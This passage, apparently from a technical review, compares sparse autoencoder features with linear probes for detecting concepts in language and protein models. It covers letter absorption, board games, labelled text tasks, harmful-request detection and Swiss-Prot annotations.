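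To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first found the main feature for each letter and any features it had split into. They then collected the tokens on which all of these features were inactive but the probe was correct, and estimated the effect of removing each active feature. They counted a token as absorbed if the largest effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and the feature responsible had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

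They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and SAEs with a low L0, with no obvious pattern by layer. The effect of width makes sense, because a wider SAE has room for more single-word features and so more chances for absorption.

Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out tokens on which the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed concept. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing features at the original token changes little.

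In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the removal test with a calculation that works at any layer. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. On each token, the score is the share of the letter's direction that comes from features other than the main ones:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i \, (d_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i \, (d_i \cdot p) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i \, (d_i \cdot p)}$$

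The first sum includes only features that point partly towards the probe. If the main feature is inactive, as on "short", $A$ is 1. If it supplies three quarters of the letter's direction, $A$ is 0.25. If the main features account for the whole direction, $A$ is 0. The final score is the average of $A$ over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

With the benchmark's settings, other features count no matter how little they overlap with the probe. Some of that overlap may be accidental, so this measure could overstate absorption. The older measure understates it, and rates from the two aren't comparable.

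### SAEs designed to avoid absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective. They put the features in a fixed order and required several groups, each containing the previous one, to reconstruct the activation alone. If $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

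$$\sum_{m \in M} \big\| x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \big\|^2$$

The groups in the largest SAEs had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first group must perform as well as possible with few features, which favours general concepts.

The two-concept example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general feature is in the first group and the specific one is in a later group. When both concepts are present, the first group can produce only $(1-\delta) f_1$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Full absorption raises this error from 1 to 2, a penalty that an ordinary SAE doesn't have. The penalty disappears if both features are in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other. The incentive for absorption is then the same as in an ordinary SAE.

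Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, using the *SAEBench* tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90 per cent, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50 per cent longer. Karvonen and colleagues also found that widening other SAEs from about 4,000 features to 65,000 made absorption worse, while widening Matryoshka SAEs made it only slightly worse. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage on the benchmark's tests when L0 was above 200, which is higher than researchers normally use.

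The design has other limits. *HiPACE* (2026) argues that once the general concept has its own feature, a specific feature is worth firing only if it reduces the squared error by more than the sparsity penalty it adds. A strong penalty could therefore make an SAE lose the specific concept while keeping the general one. This argument applies only if the general feature has formed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing ensures the same features will reappear when researchers retrain the SAE or change its sparsity, so they may have to redo the labels.

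In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each specific feature has a parent and can fire only when the parent fires, which rules out full absorption between the two. In GPT-2 small, their SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. They did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and better with only 6,000 features.

But a parent feature can fire even when the hierarchy isn't sensible. One feature in a Tree SAE responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly whenever another feature detects "Republican" or "Democrat", and a threshold of zero would count all these weak firings as false alarms for time. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to resemble the specific concept's direction before they accept a pair as parent and child.

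### Thousands of known concepts

Reducing absorption doesn't close the whole gap between features and probes. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 about 0.09 below the probes'. The data has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept can occur only with its parent, and concepts are also correlated in other ways.

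As with first letters, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Each concept in this data is a single direction, so the shortfall can't come from concepts that are too complex for a linear detector. Part of it probably comes from the SAEs' size, because an SAE that is too small tends to mix several concepts in one feature. These SAEs had 4,096 features, a quarter of the number of concepts. The researchers chose this size deliberately because they expect SAEs for real language models to be too small as well.

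The two averages aren't strictly comparable. The SAE's score is an average over its features, each compared with the concept whose direction it matches best, so a concept that no feature matches doesn't lower it. The probes' score is an average over the 4,096 most common concepts, and this difference favours the SAE. However, the researchers tuned the probes' thresholds but counted a feature as firing at any value above zero. Tuning the features' thresholds as well might have raised their precision.

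An SAE could reconstruct activations well without learning good features. Matching Pursuit SAEs select features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. They had the best reconstructions of all the designs but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the concepts in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but their F1 fell. They seem to use accidental overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the concepts.

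### Chess and Othello

Board games fall between synthetic data and ordinary text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. A program can work out the exact board position after every move. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth of the model's eight layers.

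They labelled each position with simple properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, chess has 768 of these. Othello has 128. Their first measure, coverage, is the average over all properties $g$ in the list $G$ of the best F1 that any feature achieves:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \; \max_{i,\,t} \; F_1(\text{feature } i \text{ above threshold } t;\; g)$$

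The ten thresholds ranged from zero to 90 per cent of the feature's maximum activation. A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has a feature that detects it perfectly.

The second measure, board reconstruction, tests whether the features together contain enough information to rebuild the board. For each board property, the researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature that detects it with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever at least one of its features fired. They then averaged the F1 of the predicted board over all positions. The table gives the best scores for the pieces on the board. The control is an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights.

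| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly pick up something the models learned, but probes detect single pieces far better. In the paper's breakdown of the chess results by property, the SAE's scores for piece positions are lower, at 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

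Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Suppose five features each detect a different arrangement that includes the knight, and each covers a different fifth of the positions where the knight is on f3. With no false positives, each feature has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, but together they cover all of those positions. Scoring the features one at a time would make it seem that the SAE had mostly missed the concept.

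The paper's reconstruction score is somewhat generous because it uses the best threshold for each test board, and choosing that threshold requires already knowing the board.

The researchers also tested properties that matter for chess strategy, such as forks, which are simultaneous attacks on several pieces, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king to capture.

| Property | Probe | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction | Coverage, random model |
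|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Some high scores are less impressive when compared with the random-model control. Coverage for having a queen is 0.96, only slightly above the random model's 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such properties can correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation, and even a random network passes on that information.

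The score of 0.54 for being able to give check is barely better than the control's 0.52. A feature that is always on would score 0.52 if the player could give check in about 35 per cent of positions. The probe on the random model scored only 0.19 for this property, which is less than it would have scored in that case by always answering "yes". This suggests that the researchers didn't tune the probes' thresholds for F1, although they did tune the features' thresholds. If so, the probes' scores for difficult properties such as forks and pins may be too low.

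Low probe scores also make it harder to judge the SAE. Because the labels are exact, careless annotation can't explain a score of 0.38, but the model may not represent forks and pins linearly, or at all.

Even when labels are exact, misleading cues can inflate a score. At the start of a game most pieces are on their starting squares, so the move number alone predicts much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it didn't. The researchers left these pieces out of their main tests.

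The concepts must also match the ones the model represents. In earlier work on these models, linear probes failed when the labels distinguished white from black pieces but succeeded when they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, although both sets of labels are exactly correct. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move. One of their features fires for knights on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it is. They think it may represent an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank. The feature would look imprecise if it were scored as a detector for a knight on e2.

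### From exact labels to looser concepts

First letters are probably an extreme case of absorption. Every word has a first letter, so any single-word feature can absorb one. A topic such as baseball has fewer specific concepts that always imply it. Pooling could also hide absorption. If a baseball feature doesn't fire on "umpire", it may still fire elsewhere in the post, and the post would then count as a hit. The letter tests score each token separately, so they don't measure how much absorption would reduce recall over whole texts.

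Absorption also affects features based on meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. This is a single example, without a measured rate.

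The labels in these tests are exact, since a token either starts with S or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether a comment is rude. A probe learns the annotators' definition of rudeness, while a feature could follow a different but reasonable definition and get a low F1. These tests therefore can't show how much of the probes' lead on vague concepts would come from learning the annotators' choices.

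The synthetic tests also assume that every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, and that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they overlap. They regard their data as a minimum test because an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a language model, though one that passes could still fail there.

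## Comparisons on labelled text classification tasks

No rule defines concepts such as sentiment or harmful intent, so comparisons on ordinary text depend on labels from people or language models. The results also depend heavily on how researchers choose the feature. In one large study, features chosen by their machine-written descriptions did poorly, while features chosen with labelled examples came close to a linear probe. Probes that combine many SAE features have mostly not done better than ordinary probes.

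### Choosing by description or by labelled data

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested both ways of choosing a feature. They used machine-written feature descriptions from Neuronpedia as concepts, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that express each concept. The negative examples were Gemma's ordinary answers to randomly chosen instructions.

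Each concept had 144 training examples, which cost less than a cent to generate, and about 72 test examples. The test set also had a few hard negatives, passages that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, one might be a passage about a savings bank. Each method scored every token, and the researchers averaged the scores over each passage. The table gives the mean AUROC over the concepts.

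| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
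| SAE feature the description came from | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

The researchers used labelled data to choose a feature by computing every feature's AUROC on the training examples and keeping the feature with the highest score. This raised the mean from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the linear probe. The SAEs usually had a feature that detected the concept well, but it often wasn't the one with the matching description. Features chosen with labelled data did about equally well in both models, while those chosen by description did much worse in the larger one.

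The score of 0.695 is a direct test of the descriptions, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages to match them, but it doesn't show how the descriptions fail. As explained earlier, a feature that never fires on negative examples has an AUROC of (1 + recall)/2. A feature that fires on 39 per cent of the correct passages and no others would therefore score 0.695. Its description would have the right subject but be too broad.

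Word counts alone scored 0.914, almost the same as the chosen features. Many of these concepts must be recognisable from vocabulary, so the results may not extend to more abstract ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss higher-level concepts, and they attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions.

They also measured F1, first with half of the examples positive and then with 3,600 extra negatives, which lowered the prevalence to about 1 per cent. For each method, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1. In their chart of mean F1, the order of the methods barely changed, although SAE features might have been expected to gain from the lower prevalence because they are inactive on most text. The described features did poorly in both settings.

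Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, found a similar weakness when they used each passage's highest token score instead of the average. On ten of the concepts, the described features had a mean AUROC of 0.704. They also computed a difference in means from 25 sentences per concept, which a language model wrote in closely matched pairs with and without the concept, and it scored 0.892. Against hard negatives alone, the features scored 0.693 and the difference in means 0.856, though each concept had only two to eight hard negatives. They didn't use the language model's sentences to choose a feature, so the results can't separate the effect of a poor description from that of a poor SAE.

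### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features help in building classifiers. Their 113 datasets include tasks such as recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and front-page headlines. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five methods that work directly on the model's activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

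With so many methods and datasets, SAE probes would sometimes win by luck, and choosing the winner by its test score would count that luck as an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with the five baselines alone and again with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available.

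For example, suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best baseline scores 0.90, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on the test data and the baseline scores 0.90, the practitioner's test score is 0.02 lower than it would have been without the SAE probe as an option.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues weren't surprised, because ordinary probes do well with plenty of clean data. They had hoped that SAE probes would do better in harder conditions, where using a small set of meaningful features might make a probe less likely to fit noise.

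| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent of examples positive | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
| Distribution shift | Test text of a different kind, on 8 datasets | SAE probes often worse |

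Validation data is unreliable for choosing probes when its labels are wrong or the test text is different, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression for label noise and distribution shift. In the other conditions, the selection procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets at a time, so the lack of improvement wasn't because it failed to select them.

In one of the shifted datasets, the task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test text into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature fired less strongly in all of them than in English, and not at all in French.

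The probes may also have generalised poorly because they relied on irrelevant features. To test this, the researchers asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance, based on the features' descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering task. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features weren't the main problem.

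Across eight SAE designs published from 2023 to 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer designs tended to perform slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Reducing absorption, as Matryoshka SAEs do, doesn't seem to give much better classifiers on these tasks.

The 113 tasks have since become a standard test for new methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses them to evaluate a new way of learning features, with probes limited to the best one or five features, and reports results close to those of the strongest SAEs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds no improvement from its design in a test on a small model. It also groups the tasks into 60 families of related concepts and treats each family as a unit when estimating uncertainty. Because many of the tasks are related, results on all 113 are weaker evidence than results on 113 unrelated tasks would be.

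### An early positive report and its correction

Two of the paper's authors, signing as Subhash and Josh, had earlier published more hopeful results in a blog post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" On more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. They seemed especially robust to wrong labels. With 30 per cent of the training labels flipped, they beat logistic regression on more than 40 per cent of the datasets, and with more flipped, on over 60 per cent.

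The authors later added a note to the post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative". SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines, and the authors no longer recommend them as a useful addition to a practitioner's tools.

Part of the change probably comes from what they measured. The post counted how often SAE probes won on test data. Winning a third of the time is useful only if a practitioner can tell beforehand when it will happen, which the quiver of arrows tests. The post also reported that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there was little training data. Choosing the SAE partly by its test results favoured the SAE probes, although the authors chose the best baseline by its test results too.

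As described earlier, much of the apparent benefit of pooling SAE features over all tokens disappeared once an ordinary probe could also use every token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point to the same issue in a study by Gallifant and colleagues, which reported positive results for SAE classifiers but compared them with baselines that used only the last token. They caution that the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement between the two studies, which also differ in their models, data and classifiers.

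### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested generalisation in more detail on one concept, whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get the model to comply. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as asking how many words a harmful sentence contains. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

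They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary one, because it would have fewer ways to exploit accidental patterns in the training data. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts, and the best single feature did worse. Training the SAE further on chat data improved the single-feature result, but not enough to match the ordinary probe. Sparse probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalised less well than the ordinary probe.

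Some of the shortfall comes from information that the SAE loses. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. The researchers were unsure what caused the rest. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts. Or the model might represent it as a single concept that the SAE failed to learn.

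In a comment under the post, the researcher Sam Marks disputed how much can be learned about SAEs from the result, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a separate question from whether the SAE found the right ones. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap implies the SAE hadn't found the right concepts for the task. The team gave SAE research a lower priority after these and other negative results.

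### Few positive examples and concepts with many values

Some concepts have very few positive examples but many negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 features, on 1 to 10 positive examples (spam emails or dishonest answers). They compared using all the available negatives with using only as many negatives as positives.

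For the five best probes, using all 1,750 ordinary emails raised mean AUROC by 0.045. On the honesty task, using all 340 negatives raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives barely changed AUROC. The benefit also didn't clearly transfer from emails to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent fell by 0.031. These averages combine different kinds of probe, so they don't show whether SAE features helped.

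Extra negatives should also help someone choosing a single feature by F1. Suppose there is one spam example, and an unrelated feature that fires on 1 per cent of ordinary emails happens to fire on it. With ten negatives, the feature has a 90 per cent chance of causing no false alarms and getting a perfect F1. With 1,750 negatives, it would cause about 17 false alarms and get an F1 of about 0.1. Recall remains very uncertain, however, because adding ordinary emails doesn't test whether a feature misses other kinds of spam.

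Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped the best probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the average result worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style, but SAE probes continued to improve.

A yes-or-no task also leaves out the variety within a concept such as animals or countries. Appapogu and colleagues compared SAE features with probes on six such concepts, but they scored the text a model produced under steering rather than how well each method detected the concept. On the smallest model, the SAE features scored 0.99 out of 2, against 1.54 for a linear probe and 1.59 for a difference-in-means method. However, the probe and the difference-in-means method started from the average activation of the positive examples, and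 the SAE features did not. A single difference-in-means direction without that starting point scored 1.04, so the low SAE score may have little to do with the choice of features.

### Finding problems in a dataset

SAE features helped researchers notice flaws in several datasets. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running their comparison. The corrections also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the same cues, so the comparison may slightly understate the value of the SAE.

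Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes with the punctuation feature and the mislabelled grammar sentences described earlier, but they later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems. For example, many of the sentences labelled "grammatical" that logistic regression classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical.

The SAE was still convenient because many of its features already had descriptions, but the researchers hadn't found a flaw that only the SAE could reveal.

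### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong kind of task. In a detection task, the researcher names a concept and looks for the best detector of it. Probes should do well here because they learn directly from labelled examples, while an SAE's reconstruction loses information. Steering a model towards a concept and removing a topic from its knowledge also start with a known concept.

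Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it. Suppose a newspaper wants to know what makes readers click on a headline. With probes, researchers would have to guess the relevant concepts and label examples of each. An SAE provides thousands of candidates without anyone choosing concepts in advance, and the researchers can then check which ones predict clicks. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that nobody knew was relevant.

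Peng and colleagues point to two successes of this kind. One study, which shares authors with their paper, used SAEs to find concepts that predict engagement with headlines and the party of speakers in Congress, including protest and criticism of congressional inaction. Another study looked for the concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or after writing the first line of a poem. Peng and colleagues suggest similar searches for concepts that bias a model's output or predict health outcomes. They also cite some positive results for known concepts, and don't claim that SAEs are useless there.

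This argument explains why a method can lose at detection and still be useful, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested an alternative in which a language model searches a database of activations and the text that produced them. They asked each method for the five main concepts in the average activation of a passage. On summaries of bills in Congress and short Wikipedia paragraphs, the search covered nearly twice as much of the content as the SAE, according to a language model that scored the answers.

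That comparison has limits as evidence against Peng and colleagues. The search did badly on the bills at first because its database had few legal documents, so the researchers added some. Being easy to add documents to is a real advantage of the search, but the SAE didn't get the same help. The task was also to describe single passages, whereas Peng and colleagues are mainly interested in finding concepts that predict an outcome across many texts.

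Discovering concepts with SAE features also depends on accurate descriptions. If a feature predicts clicks, someone still has to work out what it represents, and results from Wu and colleagues suggest that machine-written descriptions are often unreliable. The usual check compares the texts on which the feature fires with the texts a language model judges to fit the description. This check applies relevance-based labelling after the concept has been found, so discovery and relevance-based labelling complement each other.

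### Whether losing to a probe makes a label wrong

A feature can perform worse than a probe at classification and still have an accurate label. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish the evidence for a feature's description from the evidence for a classifier. A good description predicts when the feature fires on new examples, including near misses, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones, while a good classifier has to beat suitable baselines on new data. If a feature fires on 90 per cent of baseball posts and hardly any others, "baseball" is a reasonable label even if a probe finds 97 per cent.

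The kind of error a feature makes matters more than whether it scores below the probe. The "living room" feature fails on French text, so a more accurate label would be "the English phrase 'living room'". If a probe detects the concept in examples that the feature misses, the information is in the activations, and the feature responds to something narrower.

The described features in the study by Wu and colleagues differ because the researchers based each feature's test on its own description. A low score is therefore evidence against the description, whether or not a probe does better.

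A high score doesn't show that a label is right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78, although it seemed to respond to strings of numbers. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99, and the labelled data supported a better name for it than its machine-written description, "names of researchers and scientific authors".

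A feature may also match a different definition of a concept from the one the annotators used. One commenter under the DeepMind post pointed out that such a feature for harmful intent would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but might be a better guide to the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing whether the feature predicts the model's decisions, such as whether it will refuse a request.

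## Studies that use expert annotations in science and medicine

Biologists, doctors and physicists label data for their own work, and researchers have used those labels to name SAE features. Because the labels weren't made for SAEs, a close match between a feature and a label is hard to attribute to how the researchers chose their concepts. However, the labels have gaps and may not cover what a model has learned.

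### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou's study, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025 after a 2024 preprint, set the pattern for most of this work. They trained SAEs on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 protein language model, which has 8 million parameters. In the preprint, up to 2,548 features per layer matched 143 of the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons for 15 concepts. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2, so the count may have changed between versions of the study.

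The gap between 2,548 matching features and 46 matching neurons arises partly because each SAE has 10,240 features, while each layer has only 320 neurons. As a share of the total, 25 per cent of the features matched, compared with 14 per cent of the neurons. The number of concepts covered is a better measure, but it also favours the SAE, since the best of 10,240 scores tends to be higher than the best of 320.

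A control with shuffled weights shows that size alone doesn't explain the matches. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and biases, which destroys what the model learned but keeps its architecture and the range of its values. They trained SAEs of the same size on the shuffled model and scored them the same way. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid. A shuffled network still produces different activations for different amino acids, so an SAE can separate them even if the model has learned no biology. The matches with binding sites and domains must depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

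Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one whose best features had the highest average F1 on part of the validation set. They didn't use the test proteins to choose, so the scores are still fair, but they apply to SAEs chosen for their agreement with Swiss-Prot annotations. They also split the proteins at random, and many proteins in Swiss-Prot are closely related. The test therefore guards against chance matches, but it doesn't show that a feature would recognise a concept in an unfamiliar protein family.

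### Features without a matching annotation

Swiss-Prot concepts label under 20 per cent of the features across ESM-2's layers. The rest could be noise or could detect things the database doesn't record.

For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins, their database entries and the places where the feature fired, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72, and the correlation barely depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One feature with a usable description fires on a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate.

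Many unlabelled features therefore seem to have a consistent meaning. However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study left out features that too few proteins activated strongly. Claude also had the database entries of the test proteins, so it could still rely on what curators had written about them.

Some firings counted as false alarms were correct. The Nudix motif and peptidase S1 cases described earlier are the clearest, because a second database confirmed them. Another feature fires next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule and magnesium. Swiss-Prot marks those sites in one of the proteins that activate the feature, but for most of the others it has only a text description of what the enzyme does. Simon and Zou used the marked protein to propose binding sites in the others. Nobody has confirmed these sites, so this feature's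 firings could be correct or mistaken.

Features that match a concept often share its name with other features, since there are 2,548 features and 143 concepts, or about 18 features per concept. For example, one group of features matches the binding site of kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate to other molecules). One of these features fires on a helix and sheet just before the catalytic loop, and others fire on different regions near the loop. All of them detect kinases, but the label "kinase binding site" doesn't show which region each one fires on.

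### Larger protein models

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, the language model inside ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. They compared it with the 8-million-parameter version, using SAEs with 20,480 features for both. The table gives the share of Swiss-Prot concepts that had a matching feature in the TopK SAEs.

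| Type of concept | Concepts tested | 8 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 28% | 76% |
| Regions | 55 | 24% | 36% |
| Motifs | 37 | 8% | 14% |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 13% | 33% |
| All types | 476 | 20% | 49% |

The SAEs were the same size, so the improvement probably comes from the larger language model, which seems to represent many more of these concepts in a form that an SAE can isolate. Simon and Zou's revised abstract, which PREreview reproduces, reports a similar gain when the language model grows from 8 million to 650 million parameters. Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, covered the same number of concepts as TopK SAEs in the large model and fewer in the small one.

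Coverage also depends on how the study is set up. For the same 8-million-parameter model, Simon and Zou's best layer covered 33 per cent of concepts, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for Parsan and colleagues. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and slightly different concept lists, and Simon and Zou had selected their SAEs specifically for this test.

How researchers count recall matters even more. Migliorini and colleagues trained SAEs on Boltz-2, which predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind. They calculated recall both per token and per complex, counting a whole complex as found if it had a single correct firing. The table shows the share of concepts with an F1 of at least 0.5.

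| | Recall by token | Recall by complex |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, earlier layer | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| SAE features, later layer | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Neurons of ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.8% | 19.7% |

The better SAE covers 36 times as many concepts as the neurons under the strict count, but less than three times as many under the lenient one. Neither ratio isolates the effect of the SAE, because the neurons come from a different model.

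The F1 cut-off of 0.5 is only a convention. A feature that fires on every example of a concept and on twice as many other examples has a recall of 1, a precision of one third and an F1 of exactly 0.5.

Most features can remain unlabelled even when a study tests many concepts. *RumiFold* used 100,000 proteins and more than 9,000 concepts, including protein families and enzyme classes. Its rule labelled 13.7 per cent of the features, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained SAE. The paper describes its scores as lower bounds because some annotations are missing.

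Annotations can also be scarce for the inputs on which a model's most useful features fire. Migliorini and colleagues fitted an L1-penalised linear model to predict Boltz-2's estimate of how tightly a molecule binds. The linear model used 291 of the 16,384 features and explained 53 per cent of the variance. Most of the ten most influential features in each layer fired on the small molecule and not on the protein. Few annotations exist for such molecules, so the researchers couldn't match these features to specific concepts.

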